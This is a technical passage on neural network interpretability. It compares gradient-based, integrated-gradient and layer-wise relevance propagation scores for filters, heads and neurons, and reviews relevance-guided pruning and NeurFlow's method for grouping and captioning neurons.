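The estimate is exact when the output is a straight-line function of the activation, and can be badly wrong when it isn't. These are the results for three simple functions at $x = 2$:

| Output | True change when $x$ goes to 0 | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
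| $\max(x - 1, 0)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row the output has levelled off, so a small change in $x$ has no effect and the gradient is zero, even though removing $x$ would reduce the output to zero. Networks can easily contain this function, since $\min(x,1)$ equals $1 - \max(1-x, 0)$ and most convolutional networks set negative values to zero in this way. In the third row the estimate is too high, because it extends a slope that holds only above $x = 1$.

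Integrated gradients fix both errors by averaging the gradient over the whole range from a baseline $x_0$ to the actual value:

$$(x - x_0)\int_0^1 f'\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

For $\min(x,1)$ with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1. In practice, one averages the gradient at a few dozen points along the path.

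Integrating the gradient as one component's activation rises from its baseline to its actual value always gives the true change in the output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But doing this separately for every filter would take more computation than switching each filter off. Raising all the activations in a layer together takes less computation, but then only the total over the layer is guaranteed to be right. How that total is divided among the filters depends on the path from the baseline to the actual values.

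### Conductance and internal influence

Two well-known scores take the route through the input. The image starts out black and fades in as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and every neuron's activation $y_j$ changes along the way. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed in 2018, is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{d y_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

Conductance measures how much of the output's total change passes through neuron $j$ as the input changes gradually from a black image to the photograph. At each moment, it multiplies the output's sensitivity to the neuron by how fast the neuron is changing, then it sums these products over the whole change. The conductances of a complete layer therefore add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the black image.

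Internal influence, the score of Leino and colleagues, is the average gradient over the chosen distribution of images. If the distribution consists of the faded copies of one photograph, this is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}\, d\alpha.$$

Influence measures a neuron's effect per unit of activation, leaving out how much the neuron itself changes. Suppose neuron P rises from 0 to 3 as the photograph fades in and adds $2P$ to the class score, while neuron Q stays at 0 but would add $4Q$ if it responded. P has a conductance of 6 and an influence of 2, and Q has a conductance of 0 and an influence of 4, so conductance ranks P first and influence ranks Q first. Conductance is the better predictor of ablation here, because switching off Q would not change the score on this photograph.

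### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it passes back shares of the score. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to make heat maps of pixels. The chosen output starts with all the relevance, usually its own score. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the weight $w_{ij}$ connects it to neuron $j$ in the next layer,

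$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

The shares that a neuron hands down add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance. This is the conservation rule. (Layers also add constants called biases, and some versions of the rule give these a share.)

*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant that counts only positive contributions. To compare the two rules, we can take a layer in which three neurons feed two others, $p$ and $q$, which have already received relevances of 20 and 6. The three neurons have activations of 1, 2 and 1. Their weights are 3, 1 and −1 to $p$, and 0, 2 and 2 to $q$.

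| Neuron | Contribution to $p$ | Contribution to $q$ | Relevance, basic rule | Relevance, positive part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| total | 4 | 6 | 26 | 26 |

For neuron 2, the basic rule gives $\tfrac{2}{4}\times 20 + \tfrac{4}{6}\times 6 = 14$. Both rules conserve the total relevance, but neuron 3 counts for the decision under one rule and against it under the other.

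The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so the shares are 30 and −29. The ε-rule reduces this instability by adding a small number to the denominator. With 0.1 added, the shares drop to 15 and −14.5, but that step loses half of the relevance.

In a network made of weighted sums and neurons that set negative values to zero, the basic rule is the same as gradient times activation. Suppose each neuron $j$ in one layer has relevance $R_j = a_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is its gradient. If the neuron is active, the rule's denominator, with any bias included, equals $a_j$ and cancels. This leaves $R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$ over the active neurons, which is $a_i$ times the gradient of neuron $i$. The basic rule therefore also gives zero to $x$ in $\min(x,1)$ at $x = 2$, and LRP gives a different score only with a different rule. Programmers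 use the same relationship to run LRP quickly. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it as input times a modified gradient, in one backward pass with changed rules at some layers.

A filter's score is the sum of the relevance at every position of its feature map, which has 12,544 positions in the first layer of ResNet-50 and 49 in the last block. A head's score is the sum of the relevance of all the numbers it outputs. The backward pass can stop at the layer being scored, as it does in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application to the heads of a language transformer. Yeom and colleagues argue that conservation of relevance makes these sums comparable between layers, whereas other scores need rescaling layer by layer.

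### What attention and normalisation need

LRP's rule assumes that a layer adds up contributions. An attention head instead multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the image. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, there are several defensible ways to divide it. CP-LRP, an earlier method, treats the attention weights as constants, so the value gets all 2. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives 1 to each. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax function, which turns raw attention scores $Z_i$ into the weights $A_i$, by the rule

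$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

Finally, it splits this relevance equally between the query and the key, the two vectors whose product gives $Z_i$. The split affects the scores of everything earlier in the network, but not the relevance of a head's own output, because the backward pass reaches that output first.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They divide a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector doesn't change the output. For any function with this property, gradient times input adds up to zero, so practically all the relevance would disappear at the first such layer. Treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass prevents this. The activation functions inside the feed-forward step also need a rule, and the simplest one passes relevance through unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language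 Models* (2025) notes that early transformer versions of LRP skipped the feed-forward blocks, which would leave their neurons without scores.

At prediction time, a ResNet normalises with stored averages, so the step is a fixed scaling and shift. Yeom and colleagues merge this step into the preceding convolution. The merged network makes the same predictions but can get different relevance scores, because LRP depends on how the network's computation is split into layers as well as on what it computes.

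*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP has the same weakness. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 24 when the factors are 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP assigns them relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to all three in both cases, because removing any one factor brings the product to zero.

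They then built two small attention networks without softmax that applied the same function to handwritten digits but computed it in different orders. The two networks' AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency alone does not make a score accurate.

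In BERT, a language model, CP-LRP scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the effect of masking single words in short film reviews, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from skipping the softmax rule in the middle and later layers. That rule follows a local slope, which can mislead badly. For example, if two positions both have an attention score of 5, each gets a weight of 0.5. The slope predicts that setting one score to zero would lower its weight by 1.25, which is impossible because the weight is only 0.5. The actual fall is 0.49.

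However, AttnLRP separated important words from unimportant ones slightly better than CP-LRP on the short reviews when You and colleagues removed words in order of relevance. These experiments all scored words or pixels, so it is still unclear whether CP-LRP also gives better scores for heads and neurons in a vision transformer.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid the work of writing rules for each new architecture. It attaches the rules to the elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass, so the same rules can work for any model built from those operations.

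### Relevance as a guide to pruning

Pruning is the main test of relevance scores on components. If filters with low relevance contribute little, a network should keep working without them. Yeom and colleagues tested this on four convolutional networks, using the positive-only rule. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the correct class, instead of the network's score for that class, so that images the network classified confidently would not dominate the average. They repeatedly removed the 5% of filters with the least relevance and retrained the network after each removal.

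They compared relevance with three other criteria: the size of the filter's weights, the size of the gradient, and a first-order estimate of how much removal would change the loss. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 on three datasets after pruning and retraining:

| Dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradient | First-order estimate | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
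| Event 8 | 55% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 94.2% |
| Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 96.3% | 98.0% |

The advantage was smaller on VGG-16, where relevance led the first-order estimate by only one percentage point on Scene 15. Removing equal numbers of filters also doesn't save equal amounts of computation. On Scene 15, the ResNet-50 pruned by relevance needed 3.0 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, down from 4.1 billion, while the one pruned by the first-order estimate needed 2.5 billion. For VGG-16, Yeom and colleagues attributed a similar difference to relevance removing more filters from late layers and the gradient criteria removing more from early ones.

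Retraining can compensate for a poor choice of filters, so pruning without it is a harder test. In a second experiment, repeated 20 times, they picked three ImageNet classes at random, scored the filters on ten images per class and pruned without retraining. At the pruning levels where the criteria differed most, relevance beat the first-order estimate by 51.8 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 61.8 on ResNet-18, but by only 9.6 on VGG-16.

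Experiments on small artificial datasets suggest that this is because relevance rankings depend less on which examples are used. Yeom and colleagues scored the 3,000 hidden neurons of a small network many times, each time with a different draw of ten examples per class. The 250 neurons with the highest relevance scores overlapped by about 93% between draws. The overlap was 64–76% for the gradient and 46–51% for the first-order estimate. Gradients change abruptly when a small change in the input switches a neuron on or off, so averaging them over a few examples is unreliable.

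In the same networks, pruning by weight size and pruning by relevance preserved accuracy about equally well with enough examples, yet the two methods shared at most 10% of the first 250 neurons they removed. So a network can lose many different sets of neurons without much harm, and successful pruning doesn't prove that a ranking is right. Pruning also mostly tests the bottom of the ranking, so a score could correctly identify the useless filters but be wrong about how much the useful ones contribute.

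Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, chose the rules by search instead of fixing them in advance. They divided each network into four parts (the final classification layers and the early, middle and late hidden layers) and looked for the best rule for each part. For vision transformers they also searched over ways to handle softmax. Each combination was judged by the network's average accuracy over 20 pruning levels, from nothing removed to 95%. As in the earlier experiment, the task was to recognise three ImageNet classes with ten reference images for each and no retraining. This table gives the largest share of components they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with an uncertainty of about three points:

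| Network | Tuned rules | 2019 rule | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 26% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| ResNet-18 | 41% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16, feed-forward neurons | 57% | 48% | 33% | 26% |

The tuned rules had the advantage of a search aimed at this task, but much of the gain doesn't depend on an elaborate search. Hatefi and colleagues found that the plain ε-rule in all convolutional layers worked well across the networks. With it, they could remove 64% of the 144 heads in ViT-B/16, almost as many as the 66% with tuned rules. On these heads, integrated gradients did worse than random choice.

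The ε-rule's success here is surprising because it is known for noisy pixel maps. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in the middle of a network and that summing over a whole feature map averages out much of the remaining noise. Conversely, a set of rules designed to give faithful pixel maps for ViT-B/16 allowed them to remove only 51% of its feed-forward neurons. An LRP rule chosen for its convincing heat maps may therefore give poor scores for components.

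The best results came from removing components with near-zero relevance first and keeping those with strongly negative relevance. A component with negative relevance lowers the score of the class in question, which may be how the network rules out that class in other photographs.

The large shares in the table are possible because the task has only three classes. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 and a version of VGG-16 could lose only a few percent of their parameters before accuracy dropped noticeably, while ViT-B/16 could lose 20% of its neurons. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) extends relevance-guided pruning to language models.

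### Why gradient scores predicted ablations poorly

COAR's test is more demanding than pruning because the scores must predict how much the output changes when a random set of components is turned off. Shah and colleagues tested three gradient scores this way: gradient times parameter, conductance and internal influence. On all three of COAR's main test networks, conductance and internal influence correlated poorly with the actual effects, and on ResNet-50 even the best gradient score did worse than leave-one-out. They did not test LRP, and we can infer little from its success at pruning about how it would have done here.

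Part of the explanation is that conductance and influence measure something different from the ablation test. Conductance compares the photograph with a baseline image, usually a black one, and no ablation in the test does that. Influence in its original form measures the effect per unit of activation, so it can be large for a filter that is inactive on the photograph.

Gradient times parameter does aim at the right quantity, but only for small changes near the intact network. Switching off 5% of ResNet-50's filters removes 1,136 of them at once. The estimate adds up 1,136 separate effects and ignores the 644,680 pairs among those filters, any of which might interact. A small example shows what this can miss. Let two filters each output 1, and let the class score be $\min(a + b, 1)$:

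| Switched off | True fall | Gradient times activation | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score has levelled off, so the gradient is zero for both filters, and adding the two zeros doesn't predict the drop when both are removed. Integrated gradients predict this drop correctly because their path starts with both filters off, but they are wrong about the effect of removing either filter alone. No fixed pair of filter scores can correctly predict both the single and joint removals. COAR has the same limitation, but it fits its scores to the kind of ablation they will be used to predict, whereas a gradient is computed on the intact network.

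### Cost against accuracy

For all the filters of ResNet-50 and a single photograph, the amounts of computation are roughly these, taking 50 points along the path for the methods that average gradients:

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| gradient times activation, or LRP | 1 | 1 |
| conductance | 50 | 50 |
| integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| leave-one-out | 22,721 | 0 |
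| COAR | 100,000 | 0 |

The best scoring method depends on how the scores will be used. Relevance suits pruning a network for a narrower task because it takes little computation and has the best evidence behind it, and a wrong score for one filter rarely matters when thousands are being removed. Switching a filter off is the better way to find its effect on a particular decision, since this takes a single run and gives the effect without approximating the ablation. COAR's computation is justified when someone needs to predict the effect of removing many different sets of filters from the same network.

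A score that takes little compute can also narrow the search. One could rank all 22,720 filters by gradient times activation, then switch off the top 200 one at a time. This corrects scores that are too high, but leaves out filters whose gradient is zero because the output has levelled off. Switching off the other 22,520 in batches of 200 takes another 113 runs, and a batch that changes the output far more than its scores predict probably contains important filters that the gradient missed. The total is about 315 runs instead of 22,721, though this method will still miss two duplicate filters if they are in different batches.

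## Grouping neurons of one layer by what they respond to

Switching off duplicate filters together shows what they contribute, but the experimenter must first know which filters to group. Within a single layer, researchers form groups by taking the highest-scoring neurons, by clustering those that respond alike, or by clustering those whose most strongly activating image patches show the same thing.

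### Groups taken from a ranking

The top $k$ neurons of a ranking are the easiest group to form. They are useful for changing a decision by removing as few neurons as possible, but they may not share a function. The top ten filters for a photograph of a sports car might include two for wheels, one for rooflines and one for tarmac. The group also leaves out neurons that score zero under leave-one-out because they duplicate each other.

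Ranking neurons by their relevance in one region of the image gives a more coherent group. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues did this in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023). They used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that sends relevance back only through chosen channels, which shows where in the image a channel's contribution comes from. In one example, a VGG-16 network's heat map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band containing a watermark. They ranked the channels of a late layer by relevance inside the band and found that the top ones responded to white strokes, mostly in written characters. The results of setting the top 20 to zero one after another suggest that these channels helped the network recognise the safe, but that the network could also recognise it without them.

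Channel 361 in this group was also relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, because some photographs of these objects carry similar watermarks. But the network also used the channel to detect the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Removing the group to stop the network from relying on watermarks could therefore reduce accuracy on classes where the channel responds to the object itself.

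### Groups formed from similar activations

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example of clustering, a visualisation tool called CNNVis. The tool averages each neuron's activation over the training images of each class. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this gives a list of ten numbers per neuron, and a standard algorithm such as k-means groups neurons with similar lists. Liu and colleagues assume that neurons with similar activations have similar roles.

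Class averages discard much of the detail about what a neuron responds to. A wheel filter and a windscreen filter would both respond to cars and trucks and little else, so their lists of class averages could be almost the same. An expert who tried the tool found a neuron that detects a patch of colour in a cluster of mostly stripe detectors, and dragged it to a better cluster. He also noticed that clusters in higher layers were less likely to mix patches from different classes, so class averages probably describe late neurons better than early ones.

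A cluster may also reflect chance correlations in the images used to form it. *FlowGenesis* (2026), which describes a network that adds and prunes neurons during training, checks for this by forming the clusters on one set of images and recomputing the correlations on another. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, three groups of neurons remained strongly correlated on the second set. On CIFAR-10, the groups were smaller and less coherent. These results come from one unusual architecture, but the check would work for any of the methods here.

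Achtibat and colleagues compare whole feature maps instead of class averages. Let $\mathbf{z}^q_m$ be the map of channel $q$ on image $m$, written out as one long list of numbers. The similarity of channels $q$ and $p$ on the $k$ images where $q$ was most relevant is

$$\cos_{qp} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{\mathbf{z}^q_m \cdot \mathbf{z}^p_m}{\lVert\mathbf{z}^q_m\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{z}^p_m\rVert},$$

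and they average this with $\cos_{pq}$, which uses the images chosen for $p$. The result is 1 if the two channels always respond in the same places in the same proportions, and 0 if they never respond in the same place. Wheel and windscreen filters would get a low similarity, because wheels and windscreens occupy different parts of the photograph.

Even so, neurons that respond alike can push a decision in opposite directions. In a late layer of VGG-16, this measure put several channels for buttons and keys into one cluster. Achtibat and colleagues then looked at the relevance of four of them on photographs of a remote control and a laptop:

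| Channel | Responds to | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | positive | negative |
| 357 | the keys of a keyboard | negative | positive |
| 446 | both shapes | none | none or weakly negative |

All four channels were active on both photographs. If someone merged them into a single "button" group and summed their relevance, the values would partly cancel, and they might conclude that buttons hardly matter for telling the two classes apart. Channel 446 was also highly relevant for a third class, typewriter keyboards. Clustering by relevance would separate channel 357 from channels 7 and 94 here, but the groups would then depend on the class being explained. Achtibat and colleagues cluster by activation, and use relevance to choose the reference images and inspect the finished cluster.

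### How NeurFlow forms its groups

Methods such as k-means assign each neuron to a single group, which is awkward for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by grouping each neuron's responses before grouping the neurons.

They start from a class, such as "bee", and the photographs that the network assigns to it. They cut these into overlapping patches at full, half and quarter size, which gives about 2,500 patches. The "concept" of a neuron $a$, written $\mathcal{V}_a$, is the set of 50 patches that activate it most strongly. The next step is to find out which neurons of the previous layer this set depends on. Cao and colleagues define the core concept neurons of $a$ as the set of at most $\tau$ neurons whose removal changes the concept most:

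$$\mathbb{S}_a = \arg\min_{|S|\le\tau}\; \big|\mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}} \cap \mathcal{V}_a\big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_a^{\overline{S}}$ is the new set of top 50 patches after switching off the neurons in $S$. If only 10 of the original 50 patches are still in it, switching off those neurons has replaced the other 40.

An exhaustive search for this set is impossible because the last blocks of ResNet-50 have 2,048 channels each, and there are about $4\times10^{39}$ ways to choose 16 of them. NeurFlow scores every neuron in the previous layer by integrated gradients, with the target neuron $a$ as the output, sums the scores over the 50 patches and keeps the 16 neurons with the largest absolute totals. It starts with the class score as the target, then moves down a layer at a time, using each chosen neuron as a new target.

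The score and the definition measure slightly different things. A neuron that adds 5 to the target's activation on every patch gets a high score, but removing it lowers all the activations equally and leaves the top 50 unchanged.

To split a neuron's 50 patches into semantic groups, NeurFlow describes each patch by the average activation of every channel in a layer. It then merges the most similar patches step by step, a procedure called agglomerative clustering. The silhouette score decides how many clusters to keep. For one patch, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $d_{\text{next}}$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

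$$\frac{d_{\text{next}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\, d_{\text{next}})},$$

and NeurFlow picks the number of clusters with the highest average. Four patches at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line score 0.90 as two pairs, which is nearly perfect.

NeurFlow's search for the number of clusters starts at two, because the silhouette score compares each patch with those in another cluster. It splits four evenly spaced patches, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, into two pairs with a score of 0.47, because every finer division scores lower. Every neuron therefore gets at least two meanings, so we can't use the results to estimate how many neurons really respond to several unrelated things.

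The last step joins the neurons. NeurFlow averages the descriptions within each semantic group, then clusters the semantic groups of all the core neurons together. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if a semantic group of one falls into the same cluster as a semantic group of the other. Here is an invented example with three neurons:

| Neuron | One semantic group | Another semantic group |
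|---|---|---|
| A | petals | striped bodies |
| B | petals | leaves |
| C | leaves | striped bodies |

This gives a petal group of A and B, a leaf group of B and C, and a stripe group of A and C. Each neuron is in two groups, as it should be if it has two functions. But switching off the petal group also removes a neuron from each of the other two groups.

NeurFlow also weights the links between groups in adjacent layers. For one semantic group of a target neuron, it divides each core neuron's score by the sum of the absolute scores of all the core neurons. Scores of 6, −3 and 1 become weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. The weight of the link between two neuron groups is the sum of the weights between their members, so positive and negative weights within a group can cancel, as they would for the button channels.

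### Do the core neurons matter?

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet-50 and on GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, with ImageNet photographs. For each of 50 target neurons from ten classes, they compared sets of 10, 30 and 50 core neurons with 100 random sets of the same size. In every layer, switching off the core neurons replaced more of the target's top patches on average than switching off random neurons did. A few random sets replaced more, but by a negligible margin.

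The test cannot show that the core sets are close to the best possible, although they present its result as evidence of this. A random set of 30 out of 2,048 neurons shares on average fewer than one neuron with the core set, so the test compares the core set with arbitrary neurons and hardly ever with a strong alternative, such as the same set with five neurons replaced.

NeurFlow had a much smaller advantage over an older method that picks the neurons with the largest weights into the target. Across 100 target neurons, NeurFlow's sets of 16 replaced more of the top 50 patches than the older method's did, by 8.2 percentage points on ResNet-50 (about four patches) and 1.3 points on GoogLeNet (less than one patch).

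Other tests measured the whole network's accuracy on 50 random classes. Masking the core neurons reduced accuracy far more than masking the same number of random ones. In layer 5a, a late layer of GoogLeNet, masking the core neurons brought accuracy close to zero, while random masking had hardly any effect. Keeping only the core neurons and masking everything else preserved accuracy much better than keeping random neurons. This second test was unstable with 4 or 8 core neurons per target, but with 20 or 24 the loss of accuracy became negligible.

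Cao and colleagues also tested whether 16 neurons per target were enough by adding 50% more, chosen by another method's ranking. This made almost no difference on ResNet-50. On GoogLeNet, it raised accuracy by 25% in one late layer when only the chosen neurons were kept, so 16 was too few there. Keeping only the neurons for one class, such as bees, could produce a network that classifies nearly every image as a bee. Measuring accuracy only on bee photographs would not reveal this.

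*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) adds a second control to this kind of test. Its method connects two neurons in adjacent layers if switching off the first weakens the second and the two share many of their most strongly activating images. On ResNet-50, switching off the neurons found for an image cut the average class score from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of random neurons cut it to 15.66, and switching off the same number from outside the chosen set cut it to 16.12. The two controls gave similar results, presumably because a random set consists mostly of neurons outside the chosen set. A comparison with neurons chosen by a competing method would be a harder test.

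### Agreement with other methods

Cao and colleagues measured how much NeurFlow's core neurons overlap with those of two other methods. One is NeuronMCT, which Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues introduced in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021). It ranks neurons by the absolute value of their activation times the gradient of the network's output with respect to that activation.

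The second is NeuCEPT (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022), which searches for the smallest set of neurons in a layer that holds all the layer's information about a class score. It creates a knockoff of each neuron, a synthetic variable that correlates with the other neurons in the same way but has no connection of its own to the output. A neuron counts as critical if it predicts the class score clearly better than its knockoff.

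With lists of equal length, averaged over the layers and ten classes, these are the shares of neurons that two methods have in common:

| Pair of methods | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Both methods in the first row multiply activations by gradients and may share the same errors, so the high figures there are weaker support than they look. Still, working down from the class score one layer at a time finds much the same neurons as scoring every neuron against the final output. NeuCEPT is a more independent comparison, and only about half of its neurons match.

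Some of this disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. NeuCEPT is designed to identify neurons that reveal how the network reached a prediction. Vu and colleagues note that some of these neurons have low average activation, so attribution methods normally miss them. NeuCEPT then clusters the images by these neurons' activations, rather than clustering the neurons themselves. For the class "goldfish", this is meant to show whether the network processes a single fish and a shoal differently.

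To test this against a known answer, Vu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as even or odd. The retrained network should still process a 2 and a 4 differently, and NeuCEPT's neurons consistently revealed such differences. Building in a known answer would also be a good way to test neuron groups, since no one knows the correct groups in an ordinary network.

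### Why gradient scores do better here

Integrated gradients predicted changes in a neuron's concept fairly well. Cao and colleagues took ten target neurons and 500 random sets of 1 to 50 neurons from the previous layer. They measured the correlation between a set's total absolute score and the change in the target's top patches. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and close to 1 in several layers of ResNet-50, but it fell as the sets grew.

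Averaged over all set sizes and the last ten layers, integrated gradients did about as well as Gradient SHAP, a related method, and better than LRP, the plain gradient and two other gradient methods. The knockoff scores did poorly. The test used absolute scores, but NeurFlow sums signed scores to get its link weights, so the results support the choice of core neurons more directly than they support the link weights.

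This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who found that conductance and internal influence, two scores built on integrated gradients, predicted the effects of ablations poorly. But the tasks are very different. They switched off more than a thousand filters across ResNet-50 and measured the final margin, whereas NeurFlow predicts the effect of at most 50 neurons in one layer on a single neuron in the next block. A set of 50 contains only 1,225 pairs that might interact, about 500 times fewer than in their test. The effect also passes through only one block, and in most ResNet blocks the shortcut carries part of it across unchanged.

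Conductance and internal influence use a black image as their baseline, whereas NeurFlow's scores use zero activation in the layer under study, which is also the value that masking assigns. NeurFlow uses only patches that strongly activate the target, so it avoids the zero gradients that an inactive target would give.

The decline with set size fits this explanation, since larger sets contain more interactions. NeurFlow's result is therefore good evidence for using integrated gradients to score a few neurons across one block. It doesn't show that the method could predict the effect of removing a thousand filters throughout the network.

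### The "bee" photographs

In 2024, Kim and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 was using flower petals to recognise bees, based on words that recurred in captions of its "bee" predictions. Captions can only show that petals and the prediction occur together. Cao and colleagues looked for neurons behind the effect. In the network's last block, they found three groups of neurons, which they describe as pink petals, green background and bees. Kim and colleagues had not reported the green background as a cue.

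To measure how strongly a patch activates a group, NeurFlow divides each neuron's activation by its highest value on the dataset and takes the geometric mean of the results. The geometric mean drops sharply if one neuron barely activates. For example, four neurons at 0.9 and one at 0.01 have a geometric mean of 0.37, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.72. Because one atypical neuron can affect the result so much, Cao and colleagues use only the five neurons nearest the centre of the group.

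Most photographs that the network misclassified as "bee" had high values for the petal and green-background neuron groups. Masking either group changed the probabilities drastically and the network stopped predicting "bee", while masking random neurons had a negligible effect. Cao and colleagues then found the images whose "bee" score fell most when they masked each group. As expected, these images contained petals, greenery or bees.

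Both results are less surprising given that the neurons are in the last block, where each channel affects the class score through a single weight. Integrated gradients therefore recover each channel's contribution exactly. NeurFlow had picked the 16 channels out of 2,048 that contributed most to "bee", so removing a group of them was bound to have a large effect compared with removing random channels. For the same reason, the images whose scores fall most are largely those that activate the group most strongly, and NeurFlow chose its patches by how strongly they activate the group. Cao and colleagues report consistent results for other layers and classes, where the link between channels and the class score is less direct.

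The experiment shows that the network's "bee" answers on these photographs depend on channels that respond to petals and greenery. It can't establish that the petals themselves cause those answers, because the same channels may respond to other things in the photographs and may belong to more than one group. Painting out the petals and leaving the network intact would test that directly.

Cao and colleagues repeated the masking with groups built from NeuCEPT's neurons, on one misclassified photograph from each of three classes. For the bald eagle and the great white shark, masking NeuCEPT's groups had no effect on the prediction, while masking NeurFlow's groups changed it substantially with fewer neurons. For the bee, masking either method's groups changed the prediction. Three photographs are too few to rank the methods, and the test favours NeurFlow because NeuCEPT does not choose neurons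 by how much they raise the class score.

### Naming the groups

A neuron group is just a set of channel numbers, so NeurFlow uses GPT-4o, a model that handles both images and text, to describe what the group responds to. GPT-4o receives the group's patches and writes a caption for what they share. It can also match the group's features with those of the groups below it, which Cao and colleagues illustrate with the great white shark. They offer only examples like this one as evidence that the captions are right.

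Under its instructions, GPT-4o should concentrate on common features and may ignore outliers. This makes the captions readable, but GPT-4o could still caption a group "petals" when half of its patches show petals and the other half are unrelated. One could measure the problem by giving GPT-4o random patches from bee photographs and counting how often it describes a common feature anyway.

An accurate caption also covers only part of what a neuron does. NeurFlow takes its patches from photographs that the network assigned to one class, so a channel that responds most strongly to pink cars would look like a petal detector if it were tested only on bee photographs. Channel 361 in the watermark example would look like a detector of writing in photographs of safes, of whiskers in photographs of pumas and of threads in photographs of spider webs.

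The caption also describes only strong responses, since the 50 patches are the top 2% of 2,500. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that weaker responses may carry other meanings. They varied the number of patches from 30 to 190 and found that, on average, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same. This shows that the choice of neurons is stable, but it doesn't show whether the semantic groups or their captions would be stable too.

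## Selecting neurons and connections across layers

A decision passes through every layer of a network, so explaining it usually takes neurons from more than one layer. Ranking all the neurons in the network together and keeping the highest scores can leave some layers with none. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons this way in ViT-B-16. For each image, they scored every feed-forward neuron separately by integrated gradients and kept the top five, which is too few to cover the model's 12 layers. Even over many images, the chosen neurons clustered in certain layers. In another transformer with the same architecture, they clustered in nearly the opposite layers.

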